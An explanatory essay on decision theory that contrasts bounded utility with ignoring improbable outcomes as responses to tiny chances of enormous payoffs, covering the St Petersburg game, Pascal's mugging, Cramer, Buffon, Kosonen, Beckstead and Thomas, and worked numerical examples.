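# Bounded utility and ignoring improbable outcomes: two ways to decline a tiny chance of an enormous payoff

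## The bet, and the theory that says to take it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will result. Its standard rule, maximising expected utility, gives sensible answers about insurance and ordinary investments, but answers that many people find absurd when a bet offers a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. An agent can decline such a bet in two well-known ways. It can hold that beyond some point better outcomes add hardly any utility, or it can ignore very improbable outcomes. Both ideas are about three hundred years old, and philosophers still disagree about how different they are.

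Suppose an agent can either save one life for sure or take a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives and otherwise save nobody. That chance is slightly smaller than the chance of a fair coin landing heads 66 times in a row. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, described here by the number of lives saved. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities; *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) defines the term similarly. Saving one life for sure is also a prospect, with only one possible outcome.

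To find a prospect's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, writes this as

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o),

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, u(o) is its utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose that the agent's utility is simply the number of lives saved, u(n) = n. The sure life then has an expected utility of 1. The long shot has 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ + (1 − 10⁻²⁰) × 0 = 10⁸⁰, so the agent takes it, and would take it at the same odds for any prize above 10²⁰ lives.

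A series of small steps can lead to the same kind of bet. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, describes a series of charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, which is ten lives in expectation. Plenty of people would choose B. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, which is also ten lives in expectation, and the series continues to Charity Z, with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. To reject Z, anyone who chose B for its expected value has to say where in the series expected value stops being a reason to choose a charity.

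### Why maximise expected utility?

One answer is that over many repetitions of a gamble the average payoff tends towards the expected one, so the maximiser will very probably come out ahead in the long run. Kosonen points out that this depends on which gambles come up. An agent who took the opening bet once a second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, would have about a 0.4% chance of ever saving anyone, whereas taking the sure life each time would have saved 4 × 10¹⁷ people. If the reason for maximising is that one should follow whatever policy will almost certainly turn out best, that reason favours refusing this bet.

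The more influential answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from an agent's preferences over prospects. If those preferences obey four axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. In the form that Kosonen gives them, the axioms are these:

1. Completeness: for any prospects X and Y, X is at least as good as Y or Y is at least as good as X. Asked to choose between saving ten lives for sure and a coin flip that saves 25 or nobody, the agent has a ranking, even if it ranks them equal.
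2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. An agent that ranks the sure ten lives above the coin flip, and the coin flip above a sure six lives, ranks ten above six.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then for any probability p above zero it prefers a p chance of X, and otherwise Z, to a p chance of Y, and otherwise Z. An agent that prefers the sure ten lives to the coin flip also prefers a 1% chance of saving ten to a 1% chance of getting to flip the coin.
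4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y, with neither mixture giving X or Z for certain. A 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives might beat ten lives for sure, and a 0.1% chance might fall short of them.

Some people defend the axioms because they are intuitively appealing. Others use money-pump arguments. A money pump is a series of choices that each fit the agent's preferences but together leave the agent certain to be worse off. Kosonen notes that there is a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms.

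The axioms govern how utilities combine with probabilities. As long as prospects have only finitely many possible outcomes, the axioms don't determine how large utilities can grow. An agent with u(n) = n satisfies all four, and so does an agent whose utility levels off. To conclude from the theorem that an agent should take the long shot, we must also assume that its utility function is u(n) = n or another that rises far enough.

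### Three things called utility

Writers on this subject use the word "utility" for three different things, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them.

An outcome's value is how good it is, apart from any attitude to risk. On the ordinary utilitarian view, as Beckstead and Thomas put it, improving n lives by a given amount improves the world n times as much as improving one, so value has no upper limit. But they also cite John Broome, who thinks the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous until a theory of choice under risk gives it a meaning.

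Another sense of utility is the number that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives from preferences. Let saving nobody have utility 0 and saving 1,000 people have utility 1 (both numbers are arbitrary). The utility of saving ten people is then the probability at which the agent is indifferent between saving ten for sure and a gamble that saves 1,000 with that probability and otherwise saves nobody. If that probability is 0.05, saving 1,000 has twenty times the utility of saving ten. The same agent may consistently believe that saving 1,000 is a hundred times as good as saving ten, but dislike gambling with lives. Value can therefore be unlimited while utility in this sense has a limit, which Beckstead and Thomas describe as risk aversion with respect to value itself.

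A utility can also be the number that an agent uses in some other choice rule. The best-known example is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, in which a separate function r transforms the probabilities. A gamble that yields outcome y with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is then worth r(p) · u(y) instead of p · u(y). A threshold rule, which ignores sufficiently improbable outcomes or uses them only to break ties, also uses utilities, and they need not be the ones that the theorem would give.

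We can describe the agent that prefers ten lives for sure to the coin flip for 25 as maximising expected utility with u(n) = √n, since √10 is about 3.16 and half of √25 is 2.5. We can equally give it u(n) = n and r(p) = p², since a quarter of 25 is 6.25, which is less than 10. The utility of 25 lives is 5 on the first description and 25 on the second. This choice alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

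### The St Petersburg game

The dispute over which description to give is more than two centuries older than the theorem. It began with a problem that the Basel mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli put to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort on 9 September 1713, in the first of the letters that make up Bernoulli (2013), *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. Bernoulli's version used a die. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728: someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, 8 if on the fourth, and so on. The expected payoff is

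½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …,

which grows without limit. An agent whose utility is the number of coins would therefore pay any finite price to play. No person of good sense, Cramer remarked, would give 20 coins. The game owes its name to Nicolaus's cousin Daniel, who, as Utah State University's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts, was a member of the Imperial Academy at St Petersburg and made the problem popular in a memoir. That memoir appeared in 1738.

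Nicolaus proposed his own remedy in a letter to Montmort of 20 February 1714. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even though they can bring a very large gain. For the same reason, he thought a ticket in a lottery with one or two large prizes was worth less than its proportional share of the pot.

Cramer's remedy came fourteen years later, on 21 May 1728. Mathematicians, he wrote, value money in proportion to its quantity, and sensible men in proportion to the use they can make of it. He supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ coins, or 16,777,216, is worth no more to the player than 2²⁴. The first 24 terms of the series still contribute half a coin each, which makes 12. After that, the value of the prize stays fixed while its probability keeps halving, so the remaining terms are ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which add up to 1 and make the game worth 13 coins.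 Cramer granted that the cap was not exactly right, because 100 million coins do give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. He also tried valuing money by its square root, which brought the price below 3 coins. But the square root has no upper limit, so faster-growing prizes make the sum infinite again: if the prizes run 1, 4, 16, 64, …, their square roots are 1, 2, 4, 8, …. The same kind of objection applies to Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm, the utility function of the 1738 memoir, but not to the cap.

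On 3 July 1728 Nicolaus answered that Cramer had shown why nobody *must* pay an infinite price, but not why people refuse to pay 20 coins. He thought they refuse because they have a very small chance of winning anything and regard the loss as morally certain, meaning certain enough to act on, not because they would have little use for the hundredth million. He saw that this view requires a limit below which a probability counts as nothing, and that any sharp limit looks arbitrary. So he tried to infer the limit from people's behaviour. If a man will not pay 20 coins because he is sure of receiving fewer, then he treats the chance of receiving 32 or more as nothing, and that chance is 1/32. The game is then worth 2 coins if a probability of exactly 1/32 counts as nothing, and 2½ if only smaller ones do. In 1732 he gave Daniel the figure of 2½.

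In his reply of 27 September 1728, Cramer conceded the point about motives. He wrote that he had wanted a reason that would persuade himself and had not tried to guess what moves most people. He also claimed one advantage, which was that he could find out by consulting himself how much wealth would satisfy him, whereas he could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, the French naturalist, did try to fix it, in an essay of 1777 that Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He looked for a danger that a reasonable person does not fear at all. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next 24 hours. Such a man, if healthy, does not worry about dying that day, so Buffon concluded that any probability this small should count as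 zero, and he set the limit at one in 10,000. Daniel Bernoulli had approved of the method in a letter of 1762 but thought the limit should be one in 100,000, since the tables include people who are already ill and have reason to fear. Buffon answered that the difference, although very large, did not change his main conclusions. For the St Petersburg game that is roughly true. Moving from Buffon's limit to Bernoulli's raises the number of terms that count from thirteen to sixteen, and the value of the game from 6½ coins to 8.

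Buffon accepted both remedies. He thought calculation and common sense differ because people neglect probabilities below his limit and because extra money benefits them less the more they have.

### Pascal's mugging

The modern form of the problem has no infinite series. *Pascal's Mugging*, an October blog post (Yudkowsky, 2007), imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high. Yudkowsky worried about reasoners, including artificial ones, that assign probabilities by the length of the shortest program that expresses a hypothesis. A short program can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. He wondered whether he himself simply ignored small enough probabilities,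 and said he had no satisfactory answer.

Bostrom (2009) turned the case into a dialogue with exact figures in *Pascal's mugging*. Pascal has unbounded utility, measured in happy days of life, and the contents of his wallet are worth one such day. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future.

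Kosonen reports that Peter Baumann argues that the more the mugger promises, the less the victim should believe him, and that belief should fall faster than the promise grows. If he is right, the expected gain never gets large. This reply is unavailable in the opening bet, where the stipulated probability of 10⁻²⁰ already accounts for doubts about the offer.

In all of these cases the enormous prize is also the improbable one. In the St Petersburg game, each doubling of the prize halves its probability, so a player who declines to pay 20 coins might be responding to the prize's size or to its improbability. The opening bet has the same ambiguity. If we apply Cramer's cap to lives instead of coins, the long shot is worth 10⁻²⁰ × 2²⁴, or less than a trillionth of a life. Under Buffon's limit, it is worth nothing. An agent following either rule would save the one life, so that choice alone doesn't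 show whether the agent declined the long shot because of how much it values outcomes or because of how it treats probabilities.

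## Bounded utility

Cramer's cap was an early form of bounded utility, which explains refusing a long shot entirely by the utility of the prize. A utility function is bounded above if no outcome has a utility greater than some fixed number M, whether or not any outcome reaches M. Kosonen's definition also requires that utility never fall below −M. An upper bound is enough for declining a tiny chance of an enormous prize, but resisting Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people, requires a lower bound.

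The size of the bound M means nothing by itself, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Halving every utility halves M without changing any choice. Beckstead and Thomas therefore express the bound as a ratio: for some gain x and some number n, no finite outcome is more than n times better than x.

### Clipping and levelling off

Cramer's cap is an example of clipping, in which all outcomes past some point have the same utility. Someone with his function is indifferent between 2²⁴ coins and any larger sum, even when both are certain. Other bounded functions keep rising towards an asymptote without reaching it.

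The bounded agent in the examples from here on maximises expected utility with

u(n) = n / (1 + n/K), where K is one billion,

for n lives saved or n years of happy life. Its utility never reaches K.

| Lives saved, n | Utility, u(n) | Utility added by one more life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 1 | about 1 |
| 10⁶ | about 999,001 | about 0.998 |
| 10⁹ | 500,000,000 | about 0.25 |
| 10¹² | about 999,001,000 | about 10⁻⁶ |
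| 10¹⁰⁰ | one billion, less about 10⁻⁸² | about 10⁻¹⁸² |

An agent with bounded utility can still care about saving more lives once many are safe, though people often assume otherwise. An agent with clipped utility does stop caring at some point, but the agent in the table always prefers more lives to fewer. If it can save 10¹² people for sure or 10¹² + 1 for sure, it saves the extra one. However, the more lives are secure, the less risk it will take to save more. With 10¹² lives secure, it would risk them all to save 10¹⁰⁰ only if the chance of losing everything were below about one in 1,000.

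An agent nearing its maximum utility can still prefer some new options to others, because choices depend only on how utilities compare with one another. This answers a related worry from the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog post that defends bounded utility. One reader predicted that such an agent would care less and less about every new thing, and called the end state "utility death". Around 10¹² lives, each of the next few lives adds about a millionth of a unit. Offered five more lives for sure or an even chance of eleven more, the bounded agent gambles, exactly as it would if it had saved nobody yet.

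### The cut-off probability

Suppose the agent can save c lives for sure or take a probability p of saving N, and otherwise save nobody. Since u(0) = 0, the gamble has an expected utility of p · u(N), which is always less than pK. If pK is no greater than u(c), the sure gain therefore wins however large N is. If pK is greater than u(c), some prize is large enough, because u(N) comes as close to K as we like. The cut-off probability, at or below which no prize is preferable to the sure gain, is therefore

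u(c)/K = c / (c + K).

For a sure gain of one life, this cut-off is almost exactly 10⁻⁹. For 1,000 lives it is about 10⁻⁶, and for a billion lives it is one half. So the bounded agent regards no single probability as too small to matter in every choice, because the cut-off rises with what the agent would have to give up. It will give up saving one life for sure to take a one in ten million chance of saving 10.2 million people, but no prize at those odds will make it give up saving 1,000 for sure. When the sure gain is 10¹² lives, the cut-off is about 0.999. Kosonen counts it among the troubling features of bounds that, for some very large number of lives, saving that many for sure is better than saving any number with a probability of almost one.

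Just above the cut-off, the required prize is finite but much larger than it would be with a linear utility function. At a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, an agent with u(n) = n would give up saving one life for certain for a chance to save about 909 million. The bounded agent would require a chance to save about ten billion.

The long shot in the opening bet, at 10⁻²⁰, is worth about 10⁻¹¹ of a life to the bounded agent, so the agent saves the one person instead. The agent also refuses Bostrom's mugger. If it measures happy life in years, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of any number of years is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶ × 10⁹ = 10⁻⁷ years, or about three seconds, while the wallet is worth a day. Kosonen points out that the offer is still worth something under a bound, so the agent would give up something small for it. She adds that the protection may fail if the mugger keeps repeating the offer.

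### Recklessness and unbounded utility

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for every sure gain and every positive probability, some finite prize is good enough that getting it with that probability is better than the sure gain. Other writers call this fanaticism. An expected utility theory is reckless if and only if its utility function is unbounded above. To see why, let saving nobody have utility 0 and measure gains from there.

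If utility is unbounded, then for any sure gain c and any probability p above zero, some prize N has a utility greater than u(c)/p. Then p · u(N) > u(c), so a gamble with probability p of winning N is better than the sure gain. Because this holds for every c and p, unbounded utility leads to recklessness.

Suppose utility never exceeds M. For any gain c with positive utility, let p = u(c)/M. A chance p of any prize N has expected utility p · u(N), which is at most p · M = u(c). No prize at this probability is better than c, so recklessness is false.

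Ordinary risk aversion isn't enough to make an agent decline every bet of this kind. An agent with u(n) = log₂(1 + n) gains less utility from each further life saved and declines the opening bet, since log₂ of 10¹⁰⁰ is only about 332. But this function has no upper bound, so the agent would give up the one sure life for the same 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving any number of people above 2 to the power 10²⁰. That threshold has about 3 × 10¹⁹ digits, and Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 is far larger.

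Kosonen gives another reason for an expected utility maximiser to accept a bound. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility only if every prospect has finitely many outcomes, and the St Petersburg game has infinitely many. Suppose that the game saves 1, 2, 4, 8, … lives and that utility is the number of lives saved. The game then has infinite expected utility, so playing it is better than saving ten people, which is better than saving nobody. Continuity requires some mixture of the game and saving nobody to be worse than saving ten, but even a one in a googol chance of playing has infinite expected utility. The same argument works against any unbounded utility function, since we can always choose prizes whose utilities at least double at each step. For the bounded agent, the game is worth about 15.2 lives and an even chance of playing is worth about 7.6, which is less than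 ten, as Continuity requires.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on a different infinite construction, Vann McGee's endless series of bets, each with a positive expected utility, that together guarantee a loss for an agent with unbounded utility. A reader compared this to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which appears to add up to plus infinity or minus infinity depending on how we pair the terms. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there must be a largest integer. Someone with unbounded utility could similarly refuse to evaluate infinite packages of bets, and *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* concedes that nobody ever has time to make infinitely many. The argument from Continuity is harder to set aside in this way because it needs only one game, which ends after finitely many tosses with probability one, though it does require the agent to rank a prospect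 with infinitely many outcomes.

### Unlimited value with limited utility

The bounded agent's formula fits two views about value. On one, value itself is bounded, so the trillionth life saved is worth less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this even for extra years of one's own life, though they cite Bernard Williams as a classic defender of the view in that case. They find it even less plausible for other goods. They are especially sceptical of a lower bound, because each additional year of bad life does not seem less bad than the one before.

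On the other view, every life adds the same value, v(n) = n, and utility is a bounded function of that value, u = v / (1 + v/K). An agent that holds this view agrees that saving 100 billion people is 100 times as good as saving one billion. But it would rather save one billion for sure than take an even chance of saving 100 billion, because with K at one billion, the sure option has a utility of 500 million and the gamble 495 million. The gamble has 50 times the expected value, but the agent is averse to risk about value itself. A utilitarian can therefore add up lives without limit and still refuse a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people.

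Such a view needs a scale of value that doesn't come from choices under risk. If the scale comes from those choices, as Broome suggests, calling one outcome 100 times as good as another already implies a willingness to gamble at matching odds, so the agent can't be risk-averse about value. Kosonen notes that Broome also allows other sources, such as comparisons between different times. For lives, a natural source is the number of people who benefit.

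Buchak's theory creates a different difficulty for the second view. The theory uses a function r to capture the agent's attitude to risk, and the curve of the utility function describes only how the agent evaluates outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas note that if Buchak is right, a bound on utility is most naturally understood as a bound on value. The second view therefore depends on the older account, in which the curve of the utility function can express risk aversion.

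### The coin toss

Some objections to bounded utility involve no tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe two prospects that depend on a fair coin. In A, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In B, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ happy years is extremely close to the upper bound, B's extra happy years add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, so A is better. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausibly risk-averse. Kosonen makes the same point with happy lives and headaches. She also gives a version for a lower bound, in which the chance of one additional lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a great many additional unhappy lives.

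The bounded agent chooses B, because 10¹⁰ years gives it a utility of only about 0.91K, which leaves about 91 million units to gain. It would choose A if A offered 10²⁶ happy years instead. Suppose that a second of misery is as bad as a second of happy life is good, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of a year. At 10²⁶ happy years the agent is within 10⁻⁸ of its bound, so it has less left to gain than a second of misery would take away.

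Both the bound and how quickly utility approaches it matter here. The function K(1 − e^(−n/K)), which is also bounded by K, levels off much faster. With K at 100 million years, it gives the verdict that Beckstead and Thomas object to at their original figure of 10¹⁰.

A defender can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about the difference between 10²⁶ and 10⁸⁰ years of life. Beckstead and Thomas consider the same reply in defence of recklessness, because it is hard to grasp how large the prizes are. The reply has some force in both cases, but someone who distrusts judgements about enormous payoffs should also put less weight on the feeling that the long shot in the opening bet is absurd, which was a main reason for adopting a bound.

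### Lingering doubt

Bounded utility can also favor some long shots. In a case Beckstead and Thomas call "Lingering doubt", life in Utopia is extremely good, and historians have reasonably good evidence that it was similarly good in the past. But they cannot rule out an unlikely conspiracy theory that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a horrible past. One option would modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. The other would similarly benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. An agent with bounded utility might choose the second option.

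For example, suppose the bounded agent applies its formula to the total good in the world, measured in good lives. The official history has a probability of 0.999 and implies a total of 10¹². If the conspiracy theory is true instead, past suffering cancels out the good and the total is zero. The first option adds the equivalent of ten million lives if the official history is true, and the second adds the equivalent of 100,000 if it is false. The first option therefore adds 9.99 million expected lives, and the second adds 100. But the second has higher expected utility, because a life added to a total of 10¹² counts for a millionth as much as a life added to a total of zero. Measured in lives added to a total of zero, the first option's expected utility is about 10 and the second's is about 100.

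The agent could avoid this by applying the formula only to the lives that its own choice saves. The past then no longer affects the choice, and the first option is easily the better one. But utility now depends on how we divide up the agent's actions. Saving two billion people in one act has a utility of about 667 million, while saving them in two acts of one billion each has a utility of 500 million per act. Beckstead and Thomas also cite work by Hilary Greaves and colleagues criticising the practice of evaluating only the difference an agent makes.

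### Where to put the bound

Expected utility theory gives no reason to set K at one billion rather than any other value, but the choice matters because the cut-off for giving up one sure life is about 1/K. In the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a reader argued that a bound low enough to affect practical decisions looks like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about a problem roughly the same amount however many people it affects, while a bound at the scale of Yudkowsky's numbers makes no practical difference. The post's author answered that the bound should be well above anything we can hope humanity will achieve, though not wildly above it, and did not claim that it would guide everyday decisions.

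*Unbounded linear utility functions?*, another online discussion, includes a reply to the charge of scope insensitivity. According to the reply, people's natural utility functions may level off far too early, but proper training would probably make them level off at a larger scale rather than never level off.

Many values of K also avoid both sides of the dilemma. Any K up to 10²⁰ is low enough to decline the opening bet. With K at 10¹⁹, the first and the eight-billionth life count almost equally, so the agent shows no scope insensitivity about any number of people now alive. But some cases favour a higher K and others a lower one. Raising K moves the troubling coin tosses further out of reach, but it also lowers the cut-off. With K at 10¹⁹, the agent would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of saving enough people.

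*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* appeals to introspection to defend having some bound on utility. When its author imagines better and better utopias, the improvements seem to tail off towards an optimum. Cramer similarly claimed that he could find out how much wealth would satisfy him by consulting himself. Introspection is weak evidence about where the bound lies, since few people can picture a trillion good lives differently from a quadrillion. One reader wondered whether the intuition reflects how people get used to improvements in their lives rather than a limit on how good things can be.

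### Better for no one and worse for someone

Kosonen raises a more formal objection to combining bounded utility with total utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, W. If there is no limit to how many people might exist, W has no limit either, so the combined view has to convert W into a bounded utility f(W) and maximise its expectation. f always rises with W, because more well-being is always better, but each further unit eventually adds almost nothing. Kosonen proves that this view must violate Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

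Her simplest construction involves one person, Alice. Safe gives her a well-being of 1 for certain. Risky gives her an even chance of 1 + δ + ε or 1 − δ, where δ and ε are positive numbers. If the better option for Alice is the one with the higher expected well-being, Risky is better for her, because its possible gain exceeds its possible loss by ε. But f flattens as well-being rises, and where it does, we can choose δ and ε so that the loss reduces f by more than the gain increases it. Safe is then better overall, although it is worse for Alice and affects nobody else.

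Kosonen's next construction, "Alice and Others", shows that it doesn't help to say Alice should be risk-averse too, in the same way as f. It adds a large population whose lives are very good if a coin lands heads and neutral if it lands tails, whatever anyone chooses. Let the others' well-being add up to 10¹² on heads and to zero on tails, and let f be the bounded agent's function. Set δ and ε to 1, so that Risky gives Alice 3 on heads and 0 on tails, while Safe gives her 1 either way. If Alice evaluates her own well-being with f, Risky is worth about 1.5 to her and Safe about 1. But when f is applied to everyone's total well-being, her gain of two units on heads adds only about two millionths to its value, because the total is already enormous, while her loss of one unit on tails subtracts a full unit. On the bounded view, Safe is therefore better, and it would still be better if her gain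 on heads were 900,000 instead of two.

Kosonen also gives a general proof for an f bounded both above and below. Compare an even chance of raising or lowering Alice's well-being by δ with leaving it alone. Because f has an upper bound, leaving Alice alone must be strictly better overall at some level of total well-being for the rest of the population. Otherwise, each step of δ up the scale would add at least as much to f as the step before it, and f would grow without limit. By the same reasoning, because f has a lower bound, the gamble must be strictly better overall at some other level. So whichever option is at least as good for Alice, the bounded view sometimes ranks it below the other, even though the choice affects nobody else.

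The result is closely related to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person's good and the overall good both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Ex Ante Pareto is true, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Cibinel states a similar result under weak assumptions. It uses Ex Ante Pareto and the principle that one policy is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state. If enough people might exist, an equally weighted sum of their utilities can exceed any bound, so a defender of bounded total utilitarianism has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

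This is awkward for utilitarians, who often appeal to Ex Ante Pareto against rival views. Average utilitarianism escapes Kosonen's objection if individual utilities are bounded, because an average of bounded numbers is itself bounded, but it can rank adding people with bad lives above adding people with good ones. The objection does not apply to an agent deciding only about its own years of happy life, because there is no total over people to convert. Kosonen does not take the objection as a reason to ignore small probabilities instead, since she argues that ignoring them also violates Ex Ante Pareto.

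## What a choice rule needs in order to decline whatever the prize

An agent that turns down the opening bet may still accept a larger prize at the same odds. The weak claim about an agent is that it declines many bets with enormous prizes. The strong claim is that, for some sure gain and some probability above zero, it keeps the sure gain over a bet with that probability of winning, however large the finite prize. An expected utility maximiser satisfies the strong claim only if its utility is bounded. Other choice rules can satisfy it with unbounded utility, but few of the obvious ones do.

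### Declining many bets is easy

The logarithmic agent from the last section declines the opening bet but satisfies only the weak claim. The table shows how many people a gamble must have a chance of saving before each agent chooses it over saving one person for certain.

| Probability | u(n) = n | u(n) = log₂(1 + n) | The bounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,023 | about 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 100 |
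| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | a number with 30 million digits | about 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | a number with 3 × 10¹⁹ digits | no number is enough |

The logarithmic agent would give up saving one life for certain only for at least about a 3% chance of saving all eight billion people alive. The bounded agent would accept a chance of about one in 900 million. The logarithmic agent, whose utility is unbounded, is therefore far more cautious in bets that anyone might actually face. It is still reckless, because however small the chance of winning, some finite prize would be large enough for it to take the bet.

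*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) defines a slightly stronger version of the strong claim. The agent must prefer the sure gain, rather than merely fail to prefer the gamble, and must keep preferring it at every lower probability. Tarsney calls the view that rationality requires such preferences *anti-fanaticism*. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, distinguishes the complaint that a theory is reckless from the complaint that it asks too much. A theory could ask too much without being reckless if it required arbitrarily large sacrifices, but only when the payoff was likely or assured.

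### Why the weight has to be zero

Many choice rules value a gamble by multiplying the utility of the prize by a weight that depends on its probability. A gamble that gives a prize y with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is then worth w(p) · u(y), where u(nothing) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Expected utility theory sets w(p) = p.

Suppose u has no upper limit and the agent declines every prize at probability p in favour of a sure gain c, where u(c) is positive. If w(p) were greater than zero, some prize y would have a utility greater than u(c)/w(p). Then w(p) · u(y) would be greater than u(c), and the agent would accept the gamble. So w(p) must be zero.

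Giving probability p a weight of zero is also sufficient, because every prize at p is then worth nothing. The size of the sure gain therefore doesn't matter, so an agent that declines every prize at p to keep a billion sure lives also declines every prize at p to keep one.

Underweighting small probabilities, however severely, is therefore not enough to make an agent decline whatever the prize. With w(p) = p² and u(n) = n, the long shot in the opening bet is still worth 10⁻⁴⁰ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰ lives. With w(p) = p¹⁰, the agent declines that bet but accepts once the prize passes 10²⁰⁰ lives. Even the weight e^(1 − 1/p), which shrinks far faster as p falls, only raises the required prize to about e to the power 10²⁰, a little more than the logarithmic agent requires. The threshold agent declines any prize offered at a probability below one in a million because it gives such probabilities zero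 weight.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is reckless by this criterion. For prospects with several outcomes, the weight of an outcome is r(the probability of doing at least that well) minus r(the probability of doing better). Suppose r(p) = p² and a gamble saves nobody half the time, ten people a quarter of the time and twenty people a quarter of the time. Saving twenty gets a weight of 1/16 and saving ten gets 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, so with u(n) = n the gamble is worth 3.125 lives, although the expected number saved is 7.5. When there is only one prize, no outcome is better, so the weight of a prize with probability p is r(p).

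Buchak requires r to increase strictly from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, so r(p) is above zero whenever p is. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that her theory, like expected utility theory, avoids recklessness only if utility is bounded. They add that Buchak lets r stay level in places in some discussions, though not in her formal theory, and that this would allow r(p) = 0 for small p. An agent with such an r satisfies the strong claim, but it follows a threshold rule. Some threshold rules replace the zero with an infinitesimal weight, which is still worth less than a sure gain when multiplied by any finite utility.

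### Medians, quantiles and variance

An agent could also rank prospects by their median outcome. This requires no utilities, only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. If a gamble offers less than an even chance of winning anything, its median outcome is winning nothing, so the agent declines it whatever the prize.

Other quantiles work in the same way. The quantile of a prospect at q is the worst outcome for which the chance of doing no better is at least q, and the median is the quantile at 0.5. A single prize at probability p affects the ranking only if p is greater than 1 − q. For single prizes, this amounts to a weight of zero up to that threshold and one above it, so a quantile rule still gives small enough probabilities zero weight, but does so without using utilities.

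The jump to one is a serious defect. An agent that ranks options by their 0.999999 quantile ignores prizes with a probability of one in a million or less, as we might want. But it treats a two in a million chance of saving a billion people as equal to saving a billion for certain, so it prefers that chance to saving 999,999,999 for certain.

Rules outside the product form can satisfy the strong claim without a zero anywhere. Suppose an agent takes the expected number of lives saved and subtracts a penalty for spread, equal to the variance divided by 4K, with K at one billion. A probability p of saving N people is then worth

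pN − p(1 − p)N²/4K.

As N grows, this rises to a maximum of Kp/(1 − p) and then falls. So when p is at or below c/(c + K), no prize can make the gamble better than a sure gain of c lives. This is exactly the bounded agent's cut-off, yet this agent counts lives without limit and ignores no probability. The trouble is that beyond the maximum, the agent ranks the gamble lower as the prize grows. An even chance of saving eight billion people has an expected value of four billion and a penalty of four billion, so the agent ranks it level with saving nobody.

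### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove a result about every rule that satisfies the strong claim, and they introduce it with a story. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Next he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and its owner dies that night. *Tiny probabilities of great value* points out that one of the earlier tickets offered ten billion years with a probability above 99%.

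Each trade looks like a good one, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas turn this conflict into a trilemma, in which every theory of how good prospects are must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory is timid if, for any standard of what counts as a slightly lower probability, there are a finite payoff x and probabilities p and q, with q slightly lower than p, such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance q of any finite payoff. A theory is non-transitive if it sometimes ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

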